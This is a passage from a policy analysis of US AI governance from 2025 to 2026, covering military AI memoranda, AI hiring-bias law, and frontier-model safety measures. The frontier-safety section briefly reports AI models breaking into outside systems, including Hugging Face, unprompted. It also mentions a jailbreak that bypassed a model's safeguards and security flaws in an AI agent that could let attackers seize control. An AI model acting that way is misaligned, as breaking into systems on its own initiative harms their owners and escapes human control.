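The sections on oversight and testing have more substance. AI systems must be reliable and robust, and their users must be able to monitor and correct them. Trump also ordered research into these qualities and told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to write common testing methods. These provisions mostly protect the military from software that fails or that an enemy can manipulate, and offer less protection to a person wrongly singled out by a system that is working properly.

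The provisions on vendors follow the government's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that a mission depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that remotely switched off a model during an operation would clearly breach such a contract, but it is less clear whether a vendor could still agree with the Pentagon in advance to prohibit certain uses.

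Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against NSPM-11's policies, though agencies can make exceptions for up to a year. The threat of losing contracts is likely to make vendors more cautious about setting their own limits, so the memorandum reduces restraint from outside the government as well as from inside it.

### Did Trump remove the guardrails?

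In a response to NSPM-11 headed "Removing Guardrails on AI", EPIC objects that the memorandum directs agencies to respect rights without explaining how, and that it provides nothing like Biden's framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

EPIC's description is accurate for the text Trump signed, but Biden had put his detailed rules in a separate document, and Trump ordered one too. Section 3(c) gave OMB and the interagency committee on national security systems 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems, and told them to make it as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, including M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If they followed that instruction closely, impact assessments, human review and the duty to stop using a non-compliant system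 would return under another name. Otherwise, EPIC's description would be accurate for the whole policy.

The new policy may be weaker than the old framework. OMB memo M-25-21 encourages intelligence agencies in a footnote to follow its minimum practices, but does not require them to. Trump also withdrew the old framework immediately and gave officials three months to write the new policy, which he would have been less likely to do if he had considered the safeguards essential.

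EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", even though constitutional protections also cover other people in the United States. However, the same passage requires respect for constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens. Officials could read the passage narrowly, but the text does not require them to.

Brookings and EPIC therefore contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Brookings wrote in 2025 about civilian agencies, where most of the safeguards had survived in rewritten form, while EPIC wrote in 2026 about national security, where Trump had withdrawn the safeguards and promised a replacement. Judging by these texts, Trump did more to preserve limits on AI in civilian agencies than in national security, which is the opposite of what we would expect if security policies simply lasted and rights policies did not.

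### The rewrite of the autonomous-weapons directive

In November 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon updated it in January 2023, under Biden.

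In NSPM-11, Trump told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's policies, which include faster adoption. He did not say whether the senior reviews or the language on human judgement should stay.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing, speed up fielding or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The law firm Crowell also thought the update could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

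An update could also extend the rules to more software. Software now combines sensor data, picks targets and helps decide when to strike, often without being part of any one missile or drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating this whole chain as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends clearer definitions within the existing directive.

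Some senators did not want to leave human control of lethal force to the Pentagon. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If Congress passes the provision, a later defence secretary could not remove that requirement by rewriting a directive.

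### What came of the deadlines

Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to finish the weapons directive, the governance policy, a classified annex and a plan for computing resources. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to produce faster purchasing procedures, common testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risk.

Just Security still described the weapons update as pending in late July, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The same seems to be true of the governance policy. Officials may have met the deadlines without publishing the results. The annex is secret by design, Trump asked for publication of the testing methods only "where appropriate", and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

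The lack of a public text matters more for surveillance rules than for purchasing procedures, which a company can learn about when it bids for a contract. A person under surveillance by an intelligence agency cannot find out which rules applied, and outside groups cannot tell whether the new policy contains the safeguards in M-25-21.

### Forecasts that NSM-25 would last

In late 2024, forecasters had good reasons to think NSM-25 would probably survive a change of president. Both parties wanted the military to adopt AI faster than China, and Biden had written much of the memorandum to make that easier. The forecasts looked right for more than a year.

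Trump had rescinded the document by June 2026, so forecasts that it would formally survive were wrong. Forecasts that its aim of faster adoption would survive were correct, since he kept that aim and in places went further, with orders for quicker purchasing and better access to computing power. Anyone who expected the whole package to last, including the framework, had assumed that safeguards in a security document would be kept or dropped along with the rest of it.

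In NSPM-11, Trump complains that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made the government depend on single vendors. He also accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The 2021 commission had drawn a similar contrast with China to argue for stronger safeguards, but Trump uses the competition mainly to argue for speed.

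### Building capability or restraining its use

These two replacements suggest dividing the policies into those that build the government's AI capability and those that restrain how the government uses it, as an alternative to the usual contrast between security and rights.

| Provision | Main subject | Effect on the government | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster military adoption | Security | Builds capability | Kept and extended |
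| Prohibited uses in Biden's framework | Security and rights | Restrains use | Rescinded; no public replacement |
| Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Security | Restrains use | In place since 2012; rewrite ordered |
| Chief AI officers | General | Now mostly builds capability | Kept |
| Testing and impact assessments | Rights and safety | Restrain use and catch faults | Kept for civilian agencies |
| Human review and appeals | Rights | Restrain use | Kept for civilian agencies |
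| Bias duties, notice and opt-outs | Rights | Restrain use | Removed |

The distinction between building capability and limiting use fits NSM-25 better than the distinction between security and rights. Biden's memorandum was entirely a security policy, yet Trump extended the parts that built capability and withdrew the parts that limited use. The distinction also fits the chief AI officers, who kept their posts but were told to put new emphasis on adoption.

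Trump most readily removed limits on the government itself. Export controls broadly fit this pattern, because they restrain American companies in order to keep capability from a rival but place few limits on the American government. Trump had no general objection to restraining private companies. His rules for AI vendors in NSPM-11 and his order against "woke AI" both placed new obligations on them.

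But civilian agencies must still test high-impact AI systems, assess their effects and shut down the ones that do not comply. These requirements may have survived partly because testing also helps agencies. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool wastes money and harms patients, so a president who wants more AI in government also has reason to require tests. Notifying people gives an agency no such benefit, and letting them opt out directly reduces its use of AI.

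The appeals requirement is harder to explain this way, because appeals mainly benefit the person who lost. But many agencies already had to offer appeals under other laws, and M-25-21 lets an agency extend its existing process to decisions made with AI, so keeping the requirement added little burden.

The weapons directive is the strongest evidence against a simple rule that new administrations remove restraints. It limited the American military's use of force, yet lasted through three changes of party in the White House. Like testing, it was useful to the military, since commanders do not want weapons that attack the wrong target, and its review process gave developers a route to approval. If the updated directive keeps the senior reviews and the requirement for human judgement, that will support the view that restraints can last in security policy when the military also benefits from them.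 There will be a much stronger case that administrations keep policies that build capability and reverse those that restrain its use if Trump's officials drop both.

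## Whether statutes protected civil-rights enforcement against AI bias

Trump could rewrite the safeguards on the government's own AI because they rested on memoranda. The laws against discrimination by private employers, landlords and lenders are much harder to remove because only Congress can repeal them. Congress banned discrimination in employment in 1964, against older workers in 1967, in housing in 1968 and in lending in 1974. These laws cover decisions made with software as well as those made by people. If a policy's legal form determines whether it survives, federal enforcement against biased AI should have continued wherever a statute supported it.

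Trump left the statutes in place. But his officials abandoned, as far as they could, the legal doctrine best suited to AI.

### A hiring example

Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful discrimination if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Nobody has to prove a motive, which is useful when software makes the selection. A hiring program that never receives an applicant's sex can still learn to score applicants lower for things correlated with sex, such as a gap in employment.

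Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening program passes 120 of the men and 42 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women, so the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in guidelines in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program would have had to pass 48 women to reach 0.80.

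The ratio is a rule of thumb. If 6 of 20 men and 2 of 10 women passed, the ratio would be 0.67, but if one more woman passed, it would be 1. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the difference. In the larger pool, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

Even then, the employer may win. The applicants must identify the practice that causes the gap, and the employer can defend that practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance because the program tests a skill the job requires. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method that would do less harm.

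### Where the doctrine comes from

The Supreme Court first applied disparate impact to employment in 1971, in a case about a power company that required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. In 1989 the Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into the main employment statute. In other fields, the doctrine still depended on regulations or on how courts read older laws.

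| Field | Basis of the doctrine in January 2025 | Can the people affected sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: race, sex, religion, national origin | Statute, 1991 | Yes |
| Hiring: age | Supreme Court reading, 2005 | Yes, but courts disagree about job applicants |
| Housing | Supreme Court reading, 2015 | Yes |
| Credit | Regulation, and lower courts' readings | Yes, if the court accepts the doctrine |
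| Bodies that receive federal grants | Agency regulations | No, since a 2001 ruling |

### What the administration stopped

In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advised employers that they could check hiring software with the four-fifths rule, and that they might be liable for a tool they bought from a vendor. The commission removed this advice from its website in late January 2025, days after Trump returned to office. The advice had never been binding, so employers' duties did not change, but employers had to work them out from older guidelines and court decisions.

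On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He argued that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. He told agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority, ordered a review of pending cases, and told the attorney general to begin repealing the regulations that applied it to recipients of federal money. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its offices to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Workers whose complaints it closed could still sue, but at their own expense.

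In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulation for its grant recipients, which include many police forces. This had a greater effect than the commission's retreat because private people could not sue under the regulation. After the repeal, nobody could use it against a police force whose software sent patrols disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods. Claims of intentional discrimination remained, but they are much harder to prove.

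The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the ordinary rulemaking process to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The consultancy KPMG lists Order 14281 among the orders that the bureau was carrying out. The rule took effect on 21 July, but the bureau had already told Congress in its spring report that it had stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender whose model learned a bias from old loan records would rarely leave such evidence.

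The bureau now says the credit statute never allowed disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree. They don't have to, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But the statute protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Lenders could use that defence for loans they refused while the new rule was in force, so the bureau may have limited private suits as well as its own.

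The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its regulation on disparate impact. This would remove a detailed test that landlords, lenders and judges have used. Tenants could still bring disparate-impact cases, because that right comes from the Fair Housing Act as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2015, and the department cannot change that interpretation.

Legal form therefore explains much of the difference between these fields. Trump's officials could end the doctrine where it existed only in a regulation that private parties could not enforce. In credit they could cast doubt on it, and in employment they could do little more than stop using it themselves.

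### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of the remaining civil-rights enforcement is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley says he applied without success for more than 100 positions at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a personnel software company. He sued Workday in 2023 under laws against race, age and disability discrimination. The employers made the hiring decisions, so the court first had to decide whether their software supplier could be liable.

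Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was either an employment agency or the employers' "agent", as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The court rejected the first theory because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. It accepted that Workday could be an agent, since the employers had plausibly handed over to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants. Under Biden, the employment commission had supported the agent theory in a friend-of-the-court brief, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

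The case kept growing after the commission changed course. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let applicants aged 40 or over opt in to a shared nationwide claim, known as a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar at that stage as low. More than 15,000 people have joined.

On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had decided the opposite. HR Dive (2026) reports that she found the employment commission's longstanding interpretation persuasive, though it did not bind her. That interpretation thus helped private plaintiffs while the administration was abandoning disparate-impact doctrine. The help may not last, because judges give less weight to an agency's view when the agency keeps changing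 it.

In June, Lin again refused to dismiss most of the claims, including a disability discrimination claim she had earlier sent back for more detail, according to GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026). None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

In a filing on 10 November, Workday opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability that it says could include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In a second filing that day, it asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, arguing that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined.

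Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the features may have made little difference. But reports from people who chose to join a lawsuit are a poor substitute for selection rates, and the filings contain no count of whom the software rejected. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages. Without ages, nobody can use those data to calculate the ratio in the four-fifths rule.

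Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, individuals can still sue, but few would pay for experts and years of litigation over one rejected application. The statute would then give them little practical protection, because of the rules on group lawsuits rather than Trump's order.

### The challenge to state laws

States can pass their own protections when federal agencies withdraw, but Trump tried to limit that too. Congress had refused to help him in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In his December 2025 order on a national AI framework, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he still needed a court or Congress to block them.

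Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. Trump's order named it as a law that might force models to give false results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court on 9 April 2026, before it had taken effect. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. This was the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

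The department argued that the Colorado law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the complaint, in which the department warned that companies would adjust their software until the disparities disappeared and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Trump's officials used a civil-rights statute to attack this rule against discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal-protection cases that it certifies as important, so the judge let the department in the same day.

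Their objection to the exemption is narrower, and Colorado could have met it by deleting a clause. The objection to preventing unintended disparities is much broader. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters passed, so an employer can break the law by reacting to a disparity in the wrong way. But looking for disparities does not force a company to use quotas, since it can often fix a disparity by dropping a criterion that does not predict performance. If courts accepted the department's broader argument, they would also have reason to question whether the 1991 act is constitutional, because it penalises unjustified disparities in much the same way, and being a statute would not protect it from being struck down.

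No court has ruled on the argument. On 27 April, at the request of all three parties, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Colorado law and any replacement passed in that session. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* notes that the parties had cited the possibility that legislators would change the law. Legislators introduced a bill to do so on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May.

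| Subject | SB 24-205, passed in 2024 | SB 26-189, passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Telling people that software is involved | Required | Kept |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction and appeal | Plain description within 30 days, correction and human review |
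| Status | Repealed before it took effect | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

The federal lawsuit probably hastened the change but cannot have been its only cause. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses had complained about the impact assessments and risk-management duties, and legislators had already postponed the law once. Colorado's Democrats, who controlled both chambers, also seem to have wanted a new version, since the votes were nearly unanimous. Still, the Justice Department got most of what it sought without winning a ruling. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal in July singled out the 2024 law even though Colorado had already repealed it.

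Biased software is still unlawful under the replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets people sue both the developer and the company using its product under the state's existing discrimination law, and divides the fault between them. It also voids contracts in which one agrees to pay for the other's discrimination. For Colorado, this settles part of the dispute that Mobley's lawyers have argued for years in federal court. Applicants will also be told that software played a part, a disclosure that Trump's budget office stopped requiring from federal agencies.

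Only the state attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and legislators gave that office $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one post. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses cannot rely on the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

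The April court order also still applies. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot penalise conduct that occurs up to 14 days after the judge decides on that request. The rules were still in draft in late October. As worded, the order covers every company, so the duties may begin in January with nobody able to enforce them.

California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, go further in some respects. They generally require a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*), while Colorado's law covers software that merely guides or assists a decision, if it materially affects the outcome.

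### The Take It Down Act

Trump did sign one new law to protect people from harm done with AI, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Websites that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409–2.

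The act is not quite rights-based in the sense that Biden's policies were, because it addresses abuse by individuals rather than unfair decisions by institutions. But it places a federal duty on technology companies, with deadlines and penalties, and some civil-liberties groups opposed it because they feared that websites would remove lawful material to be safe. Legislators who disliked regulation in general would not have voted for it as they did.

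Partisan coding explains the contrast better. Supporters spoke of abused teenagers and wives, and people could see the harm without comparing outcomes by race or sex. Trump drew a similar line in the December 2025 order, when he asked for a federal law to override state AI rules but told his advisers to exempt child-safety laws. Two of xAI's lawsuits in 2026 fit this pattern. The Justice Department joined the suit against Colorado's discrimination law, but xAI was the only plaintiff in the suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures. A judge refused to block the Minnesota ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

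The Take It Down Act is more fragile than the older civil-rights laws in one way, because victims cannot sue a website that ignores their requests to remove images. Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the duty to remove them. If a later president lost interest, the duty would still be law, but nobody would enforce it.

### How much a statute protects without federal enforcement

A president who controls spending and enforcement can weaken a statute he cannot repeal, as happened with the CHIPS Act and the TikTok law. Employment law was better protected because Congress had given workers the right to sue. Trump could withdraw the commission's guidance and close its cases, but he could not make Judge Lin dismiss Mobley's case. On this evidence, a statute protects a policy from a hostile president better when it gives private parties the right to sue.

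Private suits still only partly replace agency enforcement. The employment commission can investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone files a lawsuit, but a rejected applicant often does not know that software was involved. Mobley has been in court for more than three years, and no judge has yet considered whether Workday's tools treated anyone unfairly.

The loss of federal enforcement against AI bias matters less if that enforcement was never strong. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's best-known AI case under Biden ended in 2023 with a $365,000 settlement with a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. That was deliberate age discrimination, and Trump's officials could also have brought the case. Biden's commission had published advice on disparate impact in hiring software but had little time to build cases on it, so nobody knows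 how many it would have brought.

A later administration could restore the guidance in a day and start new investigations, but it could not revive all the old claims, because workers generally have 180 days to file a complaint with the commission, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency. Most people who missed that deadline in 2025 or 2026 have permanently lost their federal claim.

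## Whether frontier-safety measures are durable or fragile

Congress gave applicants like Mobley a right to sue, but it has passed no comparable law on severe harm from the most capable AI models. Biden and Trump have relied on orders, agreements with companies, and powers Congress granted for other purposes. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty for developers in January 2025 but kept Biden's testing body under a new name. Since June 2026 he has been building his own testing system.

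This record supports three readings. Frontier-safety measures may be durable, because any president will return to them once a danger is obvious, as Trump did after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. They may be fragile, because they are mostly voluntary, depend on the president alone and divide the AI industry. Or only some may last, in which case tests for hacking, biological weapons and similar threats would survive, but requirements on transparency, wider social harms and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) would not.

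### The duty to report large training runs

Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September BIS proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter on training runs above the order's threshold and on very large computing clusters. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have anything to report.

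The duty ended with the order, before BIS had finished the rule. A finished rule would have taken longer to repeal, though Trump's officials could still have stopped enforcing it immediately, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Trump has not restored the duty, and his later measures do not replace it. Before a training run starts, a company can calculate how much computing it will need, so under Biden the government could learn of a powerful model months before anyone used it. Trump's 2026 order covers a model only if it does well enough in hacking tests, which officials can't run until the model exists.

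### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that writes technical standards and does little regulating. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

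Many companies asked Congress to make the institute permanent, partly because it could not fine them or block a release, and partly because a single federal testing body might spare them from many sets of state rules. Committees in both chambers approved bills to do so in 2024, but Congress passed neither, so no law protected the institute when Trump returned to office.

Trump's officials could have closed the AI Safety Institute without anyone else's approval, and for a few months they seemed likely to. Its director left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that the institute had dropped AI safety and fairness from its instructions to outside research partners and added reducing "ideological bias". When Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June, he told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and look for hidden weaknesses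 in foreign models.

Testing continued after the institute was renamed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's researchers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems it was using. This is good evidence for the split reading, but the institute had already been moving towards security under Biden, so its work probably changed less than its name did. In November 2024 it had set up a task force with the defence, energy and homeland-security departments to test models for national-security risks.

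### Order 14409

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. For months before that, Trump's officials had dismissed warnings about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state AI laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). They changed course after the announcement but disagreed for weeks about how far to go. An early draft of Trump's executive order would have required 90 days of testing before a release. Trump scrapped the first version in May and signed a weaker one on 2 June without a ceremony, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

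Section 3 of Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process that companies may join:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified set of tests of the model's hacking ability.
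3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else outside the company.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval of models. He gave NIST a consulting role and did not mention CAISI, so the civilian body that had remained in place after the change of administration lost influence to an intelligence agency. The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one of the order's main tasks, a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws.

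### Anthropic's models go offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing, BIS imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with more safeguards for general use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for every customer.

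According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but officials had not given it specific claims to respond to.

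The government relented in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company was preparing to go public, which an open conflict with Trump could have disrupted.

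None of this contradicted the text of Order 14409, which denied officials a licensing power under one section and left their existing legal powers, including those in the 2018 export-control act, unchanged. But it changed what "voluntary" meant. At the end of June, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one, according to the Chinese news article *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). In the article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University calls the result a system of soft compliance, because no company can really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

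### The August framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and discussed it with companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who knew its contents, reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, developers would restrict their own employees' access to the model and log every use. No single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves little time to change one that fails.

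In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents. The June order was mostly about people using models to attack computers, but in these incidents the models broke into outside systems without anyone asking them to.

Trump responded in late September with an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, hire outside evaluators, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He still opposed federal legislation.

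The following week he named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force", with the director of national intelligence as chairman. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents. The force also commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

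On 3 December the force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

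### How well each reading fits

The return of federal testing in 2026 supports the view that frontier-safety measures are durable. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, but he later asked for outside audits, safety teams and early access to models because events left him little choice. Similar events would put pressure on a successor to do the same.

But the federal government had no order on frontier models for more than sixteen months, and it issued one only after a model caused alarm. That is a poor record for measures meant to prevent a first disaster. The new order is also weaker, because it invites companies to cooperate, whereas Biden's required them to report.

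On paper, the measures are fragile. A later president could revoke Order 14409 in a day, abandon the framework without telling anyone, and let the accord lapse by ignoring it. AI companies would not unite to defend all the measures. According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants one federal law in place of the states' laws, and Google favours an independent body to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models, especially open-weight ones. But the Anthropic suspension weakens the case for fragility, because it showed that measures that looked purely voluntary were backed by the government's export powers.

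Until the summer of 2026, the split reading fitted the evidence best. CAISI kept its security testing and dropped fairness, and Order 14409 dealt almost entirely with hacking. The September accord complicates this reading because the companies promised Trump that they would monitor alignment, a kind of duty that should have disappeared if the reading were right. The difference now lies more in the government's methods. It has used compulsion over fears that hostile users would get round a model's safeguards, but it asked for pledges after models broke into other companies' systems on their own.

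### What the four explanations predict

If rivalry with China determines which measures last, tests for hacking and weapons should survive, as should CAISI's examination of Chinese models, while duties that slow American developers should be dropped. Most of the record up to May 2026 fits this pattern. Rivalry less easily explains why BIS took two of the most capable American models off the market for 18 days. The framework also excludes open models, the kind that leading Chinese companies release, though a policy against China should be strongest there. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Voluntary review depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill.

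Judging by legal form, nearly every federal measure here will fall once a president wants it to. That explains why the reporting duty ended quickly, but not why CAISI survived without a statute. Legal form is also a reason to look at the export-control act instead of Order 14409, because BIS could impose another suspension even if a later president had revoked that order. As with chips, though, the statute protects the power to act without requiring anyone to use it.

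Judged by its constituencies, the framework looks more durable than Biden's civil-rights programme did. Banks, utilities and software companies that become trusted partners get the strongest models before their competitors and before most attackers. Auditors will have contracts, and the NSA has a new job. Concentrated benefits like these made other programmes hard to cut. If the framework is still running in January 2029, it will have had almost two and a half years to win defenders, slightly longer than the broad chip controls had before Trump's return. The theory predicts that early access will be more durable than duties such as reporting on alignment, which cost developers money and bring little benefit to any organised group.

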